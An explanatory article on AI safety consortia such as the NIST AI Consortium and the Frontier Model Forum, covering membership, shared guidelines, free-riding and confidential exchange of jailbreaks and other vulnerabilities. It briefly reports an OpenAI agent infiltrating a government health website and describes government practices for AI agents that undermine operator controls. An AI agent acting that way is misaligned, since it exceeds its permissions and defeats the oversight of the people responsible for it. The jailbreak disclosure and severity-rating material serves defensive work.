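# AI safety consortia: shared guidelines, free-riding and secrecy among members

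## What AI safety consortia are and what they are meant to do

AI safety consortia are voluntary bodies in which companies, universities, civil society groups and sometimes governments work together to make AI systems safer. Their members write non-binding guidelines on good practice, and in some consortia they also tell one another about flaws in their systems. Consortia vary widely in size. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, says the consortium it runs has more than 280 member organisations, while the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, has six.

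Both bodies respond to the same problem. A company that learns something about the safety of an AI system often has reasons not to share it. Suppose a developer discovers a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets its model past the safeguards that normally stop it from helping someone build a biological weapon. Rival developers need to know about it because the same wording may work on their models, and so does the public, which would suffer the harm. But a developer that shares it gives competitors the results of its own work and may invite a regulator's penalty or a lawsuit. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a Frontier Model Forum issue brief of May 2026, gives all three fears as reasons why exchange between companies can quickly lose its value.

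Publishing the trick is hardly a solution, because attackers would then have it too. For the same reason, the Frontier Model Forum plans to share some of its safety tools without releasing them publicly, according to its *Progress Update* of February 2026. A consortium offers an option between silence and publication, which is to share the trick on agreed terms with a limited group that includes people who can fix the flaw.

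### Consortia and their neighbours

Strictly, a consortium is a group of separate organisations that agree to work together on a defined task while remaining independent, though people often use the word for organisations that work quite differently. NIST's consortium fits the strict definition well. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract with the agency, and NIST expects members to contribute technical expertise, models, data or products, support for projects, or workshop space. The consortium mostly produces guidelines and measurement methods. It has little power over its members, who do not have to follow the guidelines they help write. NIST can reject applicants and enforce the contract, which even specifies how members may describe the consortium in public, as NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* explain.

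A standards body adopts specifications under fixed procedures that typically cover who votes, how long a draft stays open for comment and how a committee must handle objections. The best-known example is the International Organization for Standardization. Its members are national standards organisations, and companies take part through them. A standard differs from a guideline in that an outsider can check whether a product conforms to it. The standards body cannot force anyone to adopt its standards, but a large customer can require conformity in a contract and a legislature can write a standard into law.

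NIST's consortium contributes texts to the standards-setting process but does not adopt standards itself. One of its six task groups works on "zero drafts", preliminary texts that NIST and its stakeholders make as thorough as they can before NIST submits them to private-sector standards bodies. The group's subject is how to test whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use.

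An information-sharing forum lets peers share findings with one another. Its membership is usually narrow, and much of what it produces never becomes public. In several older industries, firms in the same sector exchange security warnings through a forum called an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange certain kinds of safety information. A forum's power comes mainly from its terms of entry, which can limit what members do with the information they receive and keep others out.

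Self-regulatory organisations go much further. They write rules for their members and can punish breaches, often under a public regulator. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for American brokers, supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most firms that trade securities for the public must belong to FINRA, and it can fine or expel them. No existing AI body has powers like these. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies are planning one on FINRA's model.

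### The main AI bodies

| Body | Founded | Members | Who may join | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Consortium | 2023 | More than 280 organisations | Organisations, US or foreign, with expertise, data, models or products to contribute; no individuals | Guidelines, measurement methods, zero drafts |
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Six (May 2026): Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Companies that develop or deploy frontier models at scale and meet safety conditions | Issue briefs, technical reports, confidential exchange of findings |
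| Partnership on AI | 2016 | Companies, research institutes and non-profits | Organisations from any sector | Guidance, recommendations, a yearly progress report |
| MLCommons | 2020 | Companies, universities and non-profits | Companies and academic researchers | Benchmarks, including tests of model safety |
| Coalition for Secure AI | 2024 | Mostly technology companies; founders include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic | Companies as sponsors; outside experts may contribute | Open guidance and tools for securing AI systems |
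| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | None yet (September 2026) | Undecided | Planned: standards for testing and incident reports, qualifications for auditors |

Fewer than 280 members may have accepted the NIST consortium's current terms, because NIST widened the consortium's scope in May 2026 and existing members must sign an amended contract. New members can apply at any time, and NIST screens applicants. Each member's contract must name everyone who takes part on the member's behalf, even informally. In its current invitation, NIST asks for help measuring "super intelligence", which is the term the US government now uses for artificial intelligence (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

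The Frontier Model Forum is much harder to join. A frontier developer usually means a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Forum's *Our mission* sets a more exact test for membership, defining a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can meet this test without having the best model on the market, so on ability alone, the pool of possible members is probably larger than six.

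The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* also limits membership to companies that publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and that publish their guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. A company must show that its internal safety reviews can delay or suspend a model's release. It must also support outside research and evaluation, and help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years. Members' fees fund the Forum and their representatives sit on its board, so the companies oversee guidance about their own conduct.

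The Partnership on AI has a broader purpose than either. Five partners that joined in one recent round included a law firm, a research institute and a library foundation, according to its announcement. According to the Partnership's *Our Partners*, partners attend meetings, sit on steering committees and help staff write recommendations, which they are supposed to apply in their own organisations. The Partnership reports yearly on whether measures for responsible AI are producing results in practice, and has recruited people from outside its membership to help guide the method. Little of this work deals with secret flaws in particular models.

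The founders of the planned Standards Authority hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. As of September 2026, they had not decided who could join, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

These bodies overlap a fair amount. MLCommons was among the five new partners of the Partnership on AI, and the Frontier Model Forum joined the NIST consortium as a founding member. The Forum hosts private exchanges but also publishes. Its *Publications* list 18 issue briefs and five technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026, on subjects from computer security to testing models for biological risks. In September 2025 it also sent NIST comments on the outline of a draft standard for testing AI systems. One company's staff can thus influence the same guidance through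 more than one body, which makes it hard to say how many independent views a document reflects.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

Discussions of AI incidents often conflate information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, which work differently. The Forum wrote its May 2026 brief largely to distinguish between them.

Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety findings among peers. It can happen before any harm occurs, and it depends on reciprocity, since a company that shares a finding hopes to receive one later. The Forum's members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks so that each firm could improve its own safeguards. Developers can also share findings with a government, for instance by briefing an agency about a worrying new capability before anyone has misused it.

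Incident reporting is formal, one-way notice from a company to an authority that an AI system has caused harm or breached its limits. A law usually requires it. Australia is preparing such a law. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that frontier AI companies would have to notify it of incidents rapidly, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes. On the same day it released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, had infiltrated a government health website. The government called the company's disclosure of that incident inadequate. It has not yet published draft legislation, so which companies must report and what counts as an incident are still unsettled.

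Incident response means containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it. The developer's own technical, legal and security teams normally lead, with help from outside investigators or government agencies in serious cases. The simplest example is shutting down a misbehaving model. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, have promised to do this in the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. It is unclear how anyone would enforce the pledge, and Google and Meta have not signed it.

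A law that makes companies report incidents does not give the authority that receives the reports enough staff to act on them. Reporting duties can also discourage sharing. If telling a forum about a flaw obliges a company to notify a regulator, its lawyers will probably advise it to tell the forum less. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants narrow definitions of what companies must report, and it would leave most near misses (events that almost caused harm) to voluntary channels. It told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory reporting itself.

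This is a reasonable worry, but the Forum's members are companies that would have to do the reporting, and narrow definitions would suit them. The Australian review took a different approach, recommending that the government look at legal protections for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities (flaws that let someone defeat a system's safety or security measures). Such protections might reduce the fear of speaking up without leaving near misses to the companies' discretion. The government did not say in its announcement whether it would limit how officials may use what companies disclose, which is what a cautious company would most want to know.

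Somebody also has to pay for the staff and computing time needed to find the flaws that members share. Free-riding means benefiting from a shared effort without contributing a fair share. It is hardest to prevent with a public good, such as a published guideline, because nobody can be excluded from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A club good, such as the Forum members' collections of jailbreaks, isn't used up by sharing either, but members can keep outsiders from using it.

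### Where opinions divide

There are four competing views of consortia. Some people think a large, mixed membership works best, because universities, civil society groups and smaller companies know things that the leading developers do not and have different interests. Others favour a small group of leading developers, who hold the most important findings and may trust one another enough to share them. Supporters of binding rules doubt that voluntary advice is enough, and the US advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the federal government to hold each covered developer's safety framework to minimum standards. Some critics think competitors should not coordinate at all, because an agreement about safety can become an agreement not to compete.

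Much of the disagreement concerns how consortia behave in practice. People disagree about whether a body with hundreds of members can write guidelines precise enough for an engineer to use, and whether members do their share of the work or join for the reputation and leave the effort to others. They also disagree about whether a company that finds a serious flaw tells the other members, and how much outsiders lose when members keep what they learn confidential.

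## The case for a large, mixed membership convened by government

Supporters of large consortia argue that no single kind of organisation knows enough to judge whether an AI system is safe. A developer can measure how often its model gives wrong answers about medicines, but a hospital knows better which wrong answers would hurt a patient. NIST founded its consortium on this view, with a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), requested expertise in 17 fields, from red-teaming (attacking a system deliberately to find weaknesses) to psychometrics, fairness and economic analysis. Jacob Taylor, an adviser at NIST, said the agency wanted to work with people "at the intersection of the technical and the applied".

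The organisations that joined cover a wide range. NIST's first member list (2024) includes Anthropic, Apple, Bank of America, American University's business school and, as a provisional member, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, part of the largest American union federation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that cooperation "across industry, government and civil society is essential" for common standards, according to TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*. Ramayya Krishnan, a dean at Carnegie Mellon, also said in a statement to NIST that making AI reliable takes research across several disciplines and that the consortium offered a "platform for these conversations".

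A broad membership is also supposed to make guidelines more legitimate. Tests for AI systems affect people who had no say in building those systems, and those people may be more willing to accept a test that their own representatives helped write. Susan Gonzales, who runs the non-profit AIandYou, praised the agency's "commitment to inclusion" and called it critical to addressing AI's effects on all communities. Civic Hacker, a software company, promised staff, software, prototypes and memos, and wanted a critical look at how the public can use AI in ways that respect people's "lived experiences".

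A measurement agency such as NIST has advantages in bringing such different organisations together. NIST neither sells AI systems nor regulates the companies that do, so a company can lend it an engineer without helping a rival's project or working with its own regulator. According to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), the agency dates from 1901 and has a long record in standards, including those for data encryption. Shea Brown, whose firm BABL AI audits AI systems, told NIST that this record "speaks for itself".

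Membership is also cheap, at $1,000 a year, which a university department or a small charity can probably afford. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, by comparison, must help fund its safety work for at least three years. Anyone can use the consortium's results for free, including companies that never joined.

Most of these statements date from around the launch, so they record what members hoped for. They also show mixed motives. Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, said that taking part would "help inform international standards in the interest of our customers" and of the communities where its staff live and work. Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wanted the United States to keep its lead in developing standards. In NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, Laurie Locascio, then the agency's director, described the members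 as "selflessly working with one another." The case for a broad consortium doesn't depend on members being selfless. If they have different interests, a university or an auditor can challenge a draft that suits a developer too well.

### From launch to restart

NIST published its notice on 2 November 2023, three days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety that the consortium was supposed to help carry out. By mid-January 2024 the agency had received more than 600 letters from organisations that wanted to take part, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). In February Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, launched what NIST then called the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 200 members. It was housed in the US AI Safety Institute, a new unit inside NIST. TechRepublic noted that the Future of Life Institute,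 a non-profit that had called for a pause in training the most powerful models, was not on the list. It is unclear whether the non-profit had applied.

The consortium had more than 290 members by 7 December 2024, when they first met in person, at the University of Maryland. If all of them came through the original call, NIST admitted roughly half of the organisations that wrote in. The consortium is still very large, but it is more selective than the phrase "open to all interested organizations" in the founding notice suggests. NIST planned to select complete applications in the order they arrived. This rule prevents favouritism but does not balance the membership, since it reserves no places for unions or patients' groups.

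At the December meeting, NIST expected to take new applications in 2025, but it didn't do so until 29 May 2026, more than two years after the first deadline.

After Donald Trump returned to office, his administration renamed the parent institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", as MeriTalk points out. A month later, the administration's AI Action Plan, a set of policy recommendations, gave the consortium a part in developing a science of AI measurement. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and widened its scope. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described this as the first news of the body in some time.

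It is hard to tell how much work went on in between. In its May 2026 notice, NIST (2026) called the consortium's research "ongoing". But two months later NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests they had slowed a lot or stopped.

### What members sign

The consortium's original contract covers confidentiality and publicity, but its clauses on work, authority and inventions have the most effect on how the consortium runs. It requires an intellectual contribution as well as a yearly fee, so a company cannot become a member just by paying. But members promise only "reasonable efforts", and a company that lends one engineer for a few hours a month could plausibly claim to have made them.

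NIST has final authority over the joint work. Members can draft and argue, but the agency can settle disputes without a majority of them. This lets a body with hundreds of members reach decisions, and it prevents a bloc of large companies from outvoting a union or a university. It also leaves members with little protection if the agency changes direction.

Members dedicate inventions from the joint work to the public domain. A company therefore cannot develop a testing method with other members, then patent it and charge them for using it. The rule fits the promise of free results, but a company with a valuable idea for a test can keep the rights by developing it alone. The consortium therefore probably gets fewer of its members' best ideas than it would under ordinary patent terms.

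Any member can leave on 30 days' notice, which makes joining less risky for a company whose lawyers are nervous about working with competitors or the government. But NIST could lose a developer halfway through a project that depends on that developer's models or data.

The fee is probably the smallest burden of membership for a small organisation, which also has to handle the paperwork and spare someone who knows enough to contribute. According to NIST, under the 2026 rules a new team member cannot take part until the agency has returned a signed amendment naming them, and it will process such changes only after finishing the current round of amendments. A large company with a legal department can manage this more easily than a charity with ten employees. Low fees make a mixed membership possible, but they don't ensure that members take an equal part in the work.

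### What the working groups have produced

In 2024 the consortium worked in five areas: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content (text, images, audio or video made with AI), evaluations, red-teaming, and the safety and security of models. Members presented three main developments at the December meeting, according to NIST:

- Findings on a voluntary template that organisations could use to share data about how they manage the risks of generative AI. The template accompanies NIST's Generative AI Profile, which applies the agency's general advice on AI risk to generative systems.
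- Ways to improve tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. These covered how to assess a model's capabilities, how to describe the threat and how to design the evaluation.
- An assessment of the difficulties in protecting models from deliberate misuse when developers offer them as an online service.

NIST didn't say which group produced which result. The template clearly belongs to generative AI risk management, the chemical and biological work fits best under evaluations, and the work on safeguards could have come from red-teaming or from model safety and security. NIST's summary of the meeting lists no result on synthetic content. These are useful subjects, and ten months isn't long for a new body of this size. But members mostly presented findings and next steps, and the summary gives no example of a developer that changed its practice because of them.

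The founding notice promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". FedScoop reported in 2026 that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, though NIST did publish a summary of the December 2024 meeting. Outsiders still cannot see which members did the work, what they disagreed about or how NIST resolved it. This weakens the argument from legitimacy more than the others. If nobody can tell whether a union institute influenced a guideline, its place on the membership list gives union members little reason to trust the guideline more.

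NIST reorganised the work into six task groups in May 2026:

| Task group | What it is meant to do |
|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Write zero drafts for standards bodies |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Support a tool kit for NIST's programme on assessing the risks and impacts of AI |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | Identify the main gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation, with input from many sectors |
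| Bias effects and notable generative AI limitations (BENGAL) | Work with IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack |
| Documentation cards | Provide templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Share methods of measuring and evaluating AI in this area |

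The last group is a restart of one from the consortium's first phase. The BENGAL group has a more specific customer than the others, because it aims to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts.

The clearest sign of activity since the restart comes from Task Group 8, which was not among the six and deals with the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents. Its members gave feedback on ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency released the practices in October 2026. They concern AI agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls. The practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting down undesired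 behaviour, confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government.

The effect of the members' feedback is unknown. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* lists convening Task Group 8 among the agency's plans, so some members may have commented before the group was fully running. The road map has no deadlines.

NIST drew that road map from a May 2026 workshop attended by more than 400 people from government, industry, universities, standards organisations and civil society. Workshop participants and member organisations aren't directly comparable, but the event weakens the argument that the government needs a consortium to hear from many kinds of people. If the consortium has an advantage, it should be in longer projects, such as designing a test together or lending models and data under contract. Task Group 8 could become a good example,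 but the agency wants it to bring together organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, which are probably a small part of the membership.

### Dependence on elections

An agency with final authority over the work can also change its subject, and NIST takes its priorities from the current administration. In 2023 it described the consortium as serving the "priorities and taskings" in Biden's executive order. The National reports that the 2024 Republican platform called that order dangerous and promised to repeal it. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, so the consortium lost its main political mandate less than a year after its launch.

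The consortium's stated purpose changed between its founding notice and the successor notice. In 2023, NIST wanted tested methods and measurements that would work at scale and across different systems. They were meant to help people develop "safe and trustworthy AI" and use it responsibly, with a focus on the most advanced systems. The 2026 notice asks for the same kind of methods and measurements, but their purpose is now only to promote "the development and use of AI". In the amended contract, the approved description of the consortium refers to "innovative and secure" development and use.

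"Secure" keeps part of the old meaning, since it covers protecting a model from theft or attack, and arguably from misuse. "Safe" is broader because a system can do harm without an attacker, for example by giving a patient bad advice. The founding notice already mentioned innovation, but NIST has added investment in AI-enabled science and the promotion of American AI technology. Promoting American technology is an odd task for a body that admits foreign members such as Citadel AI, a Japanese start-up that sells tools for testing AI systems and was one of the first to join.

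The administration changed the vocabulary again in September 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By the next day, NIST had retitled its topic page on AI, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. The parent centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Coverage has since used both "NIST SI Consortium" and "NIST AI Consortium", and Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that other agencies also mix the two terms. This change matters much less than the one in May, because the order defines the new term by the existing legal definition of AI and agencies don't have to alter earlier contracts, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*.

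Defenders of the government-led model can reply that most of the technical work survived. The task groups still study how to evaluate AI systems, and NIST chose to restart the one on chemical and biological security. The October practices on uncontrolled agents are plainly about safety, even though the consortium's name no longer includes the word. NIST also did not make existing members reapply, though it is unclear how many have accepted the amended contract. Its 2026 notice cites the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which is a steadier legal basis than any executive order.

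This reply is fairly convincing for the measurement work but weaker for the rest. The nine tasks in the founding notice included tools for authenticating digital content and guidance on the skills workers need, but none of the six groups announced in 2026 focuses on either. When it joined, Adobe singled out content authentication as work it looked forward to, and a union institute would obviously care about workers' skills. A company that joined to help measure dangerous capabilities fits the new structure more easily than a member that joined for these social questions, so the change of government narrowed the agenda even if most members stayed.

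NIST says it selected some of the consortium's current focus areas according to "current domestic priorities" and that the consortium's activities are subject to change. NIST also relies on Congress for money, and it stopped updating most of its website during one lapse in funding.

The lost time may have done more harm. The consortium had only just presented its first results, but it showed almost no public sign of work in the about 20 months between the December 2024 meeting and the planned restart in August 2026. Its members could still talk to one another, but they could not relaunch the programme because NIST had final authority over it. During the same period, the Frontier Model Forum, which its own members fund and govern, signed its agreement on exchanging safety information.

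## The case for a small group of leading developers

Supporters of a small group argue that the few companies training the most capable AI models are usually the first to discover the most dangerous flaws, because they see first what the models can do and how people try to get past their safeguards. These companies also face the same attackers, and only the companies that run the models can fix the flaws. Each additional recipient of a method for bypassing safeguards increases the risk that it will leak.

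The argument also depends on trust. In a group of six, engineers can get to know their counterparts, notice who listens without sharing, and stop talking to a company that misuses what it hears. That is much harder among 280 organisations. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, the main body that works this way, told a House subcommittee that building on trusted relationships would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch" (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He was defending several existing channels, including his own organisation's.

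Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is small, with revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report* (2025). Four of its six board members have job titles in policy or corporate affairs. But the Forum says it brings together the teams that build technical solutions, so the trust that matters most is probably between engineers who don't sit on the board.

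### The agreement of March 2025

The Frontier Model Forum's founders gave it the task of setting up secure information sharing, but reaching an agreement took 20 months. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with members' experts and lawyers on what companies could share and what legal protection they needed. The Forum also tested sharing on easy cases, where members were publishing the material anyway. It briefed researchers at other firms on several jailbreaks from Anthropic and on OpenAI's threat reports.

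All six members had signed by 28 March 2025. The Forum calls the agreement voluntary, so a member that finds a serious flaw can apparently keep it to itself. Anything that members do share must fall into one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could undermine a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data.
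- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who may be behind an attack, how it works and what technical traces it leaves.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Information about capabilities of concern is probably the hardest to share, because a company that warns its rivals that its unreleased model can break into well-defended networks also reveals how far its research has got.

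The agreement tries to reduce this fear by limiting what recipients can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum listed nine permitted uses in its May 2026 brief:

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection | Improve systems for detecting attacks and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Change how it trains a model to close known safety gaps, for example with synthetic data |
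| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for specific threats |
| Model evaluations | Design tests and red-teaming exercises that look for safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Study safety and help make independent evaluations possible |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures on safety and security |
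| Monitoring | Improve systems that notice odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

A company that receives a collection of jailbreaks may train its model to refuse them, but it may not use them to make the model a better programmer or to win customers from the company that supplied them. The line between these uses is not always clear, since training on examples of cyberattacks might make a model both safer and better at security work that customers pay for. The Forum has not explained in its announcements who would investigate a suspected breach or what would happen to a member that committed one.

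It has also published little about how the exchange works. It says it built legal and technical systems that keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell one another. It doesn't describe the technical system, and it is unclear whether a member can share a finding with the others anonymously.

### Why the scope is narrow

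The Forum deliberately made the agreement narrow. It argues that developers can deal with more general AI problems through other channels, and that a short list of serious risks gets the right people into the exchange. An engineer who defends a model against misuse in biology has a reason to read a rival's report on that subject, but will soon stop reading if most reports concern rude or biased chatbots. Meserole also told Congress that important signals can get lost as the amount of technical information grows.

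A narrow scope probably also makes companies more willing to take part. Their lawyers can review three categories and nine uses but would struggle to approve a promise to discuss "AI safety" in general.

But the agreement leaves out many harms that people are more likely to encounter. The Forum says members share information to manage risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. A discovery that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to depressed teenagers would probably fall outside the agreement, even if every member's product had the same problem. A narrow scope is defensible for a body with six members and a small budget, but the Forum covers only part of what a broad consortium such as NIST's set out to cover.

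### What the Forum says it has achieved

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared information covered by the agreement. According to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, this included security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. One example is a question about how a virus infects human cells.

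In May 2026 the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and said that sharing information had led to concrete improvements in safety and security across member firms. In February it had said only that the information supported firms' efforts to improve.

The Frontier Model Forum's page *FMF Information Sharing* lists three announcements about the agreement. None states how many findings members shared, how soon after discovery they shared them, or whether any member refused a request. The Forum has not named any flaw that a company fixed because another member reported it.

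Some of this secrecy is sensible, but publishing how much members share each year, and how long they typically take to share a flaw after finding it, would give an attacker almost no help. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether members share often or trade only a few files a year.

Outside tests provide only indirect evidence of whether members share their defences. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, reports large differences between members' safeguards, although the stronger companies already use the defences that the weaker ones need. This doesn't prove that members fail to share, since a company can learn about a defence and decide not to pay for it.

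### Sharing information about copied models

The best-known example of sharing through the Forum concerns distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. The student gains many of the teacher's abilities at a much lower cost. Companies often distill their own models, for instance to make a version small enough to run on a phone. The Forum uses the term "adversarial distillation" for covertly copying another company's model in this way, often in breach of its terms of use.

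The Hindustan Times reported in April 2026, in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect this kind of copying by Chinese competitors, identify who was responsible and stop them. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, but Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, so most of the public account comes from unnamed people.

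Leading developers have a reason to share information about attempts to copy their models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that copiers use methods that also have innocent uses. For example, a copier may ask a model to set out its reasoning on difficult science problems and then train another model on the results, while a student might make the same request to prepare for an exam. If several companies notice similar requests from related accounts, they can probably tell the two apart more reliably than one company could alone.

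The safety argument for this work is that a copier can reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards, so the copy may help with a cyberattack even if the original would refuse. Meserole told Congress that the danger grows when developers release distilled models openly, because anyone can then use them without worrying about safeguards.

The companies also have a lot of money at stake. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person who described the findings to reporters. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* presented the effort as an attempt to protect the firms' commercial edge. The commercial and safety motives would be hard to separate, since blocking distillation serves both. It is also unclear whether the firms are sharing this information under the March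 2025 agreement, which covers unauthorised access to models but lets members use information only for safety and security.

The case shows that fierce competitors can share information through the Forum, but it is weak evidence that they will share what matters most for safety. Members' commercial interests coincide when they report copying but often conflict when they report jailbreaks. A company that reports being copied admits no serious mistake and gives its rivals little they could use against it, and the main losers are competitors outside the group. A company that reports a jailbreak of its own model has to admit that its product is less safe than customers thought, while its rivals benefit from the warning.

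Although their interests were so well aligned, the companies shared only limited information about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, welcomes the effort as a strong first step but calls for more government oversight. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls industry defences "necessary, but insufficient" and argues for government intervention. None of these accounts gives an example of the companies stopping a copier by working together.

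### When a member's flaw reached the White House

Trust between two members, Amazon and Anthropic, faced a harder test in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the treasury secretary, which he did the same day.

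At least five other companies contacted senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone.

Anthropic disputed that the flaw was serious. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found in Amazon's tests. The company still trained a new safeguard, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

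Direct communication between the companies alerted Anthropic to the flaw quickly. None of these accounts mentions the Forum's channel, so Amazon may have used an ordinary business contact. But the episode weakens the claim that companies can speak freely in a small group because few people will hear them. One member's finding reached officials within days, and those officials had the power to take another member's product off the market.

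Amazon may have been right to warn the government if it believed the danger was serious. As one of Anthropic's largest investors, it also had a financial reason to want Fable 5 to succeed. Still, a company deciding whether to tell other members about a flaw in its own model now has to consider that one of them might tell the White House.

The dispute also led to some useful work on rating jailbreaks. Developers and officials had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In November the Forum released the first version of a similar scale. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) likens it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

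The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* gives four scores that together determine a jailbreak's rating:

- **Capability gain:** in Anthropic's draft, this meant how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do.
- **Capability scope:** the draft counted how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for.
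- **Ease of deployment:** the draft looked at how much human effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Ease of discovery:** the draft asked how easily someone could obtain the technique.

The Forum's categories are almost the same as those Anthropic proposed at the end of June, which suggests that a small group can turn one member's draft into shared guidance in under five months. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly. Its announcement includes supportive statements from five members but none from Meta, so it is hard to know how widely even the six companies will use the scale.

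### Who is left out

Critics object that a small group excludes people who find flaws or are harmed by them. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many frontier developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he reports that developers listen to outside findings but dispute their severity, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act at all. A university researcher with no contacts inside these companies is unlikely to do better than FAR.AI, which has many.

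The Forum can reply that it shares a good deal with outsiders. It publishes guidance on topics such as safety thresholds and outside assessments, and it has held meetings every two months where members' staff and external biosafety experts discuss threats and safeguards. It is accepting public comments on the jailbreak scale until 21 December 2026, so outsiders can influence a later version, though members have already settled the basic structure.

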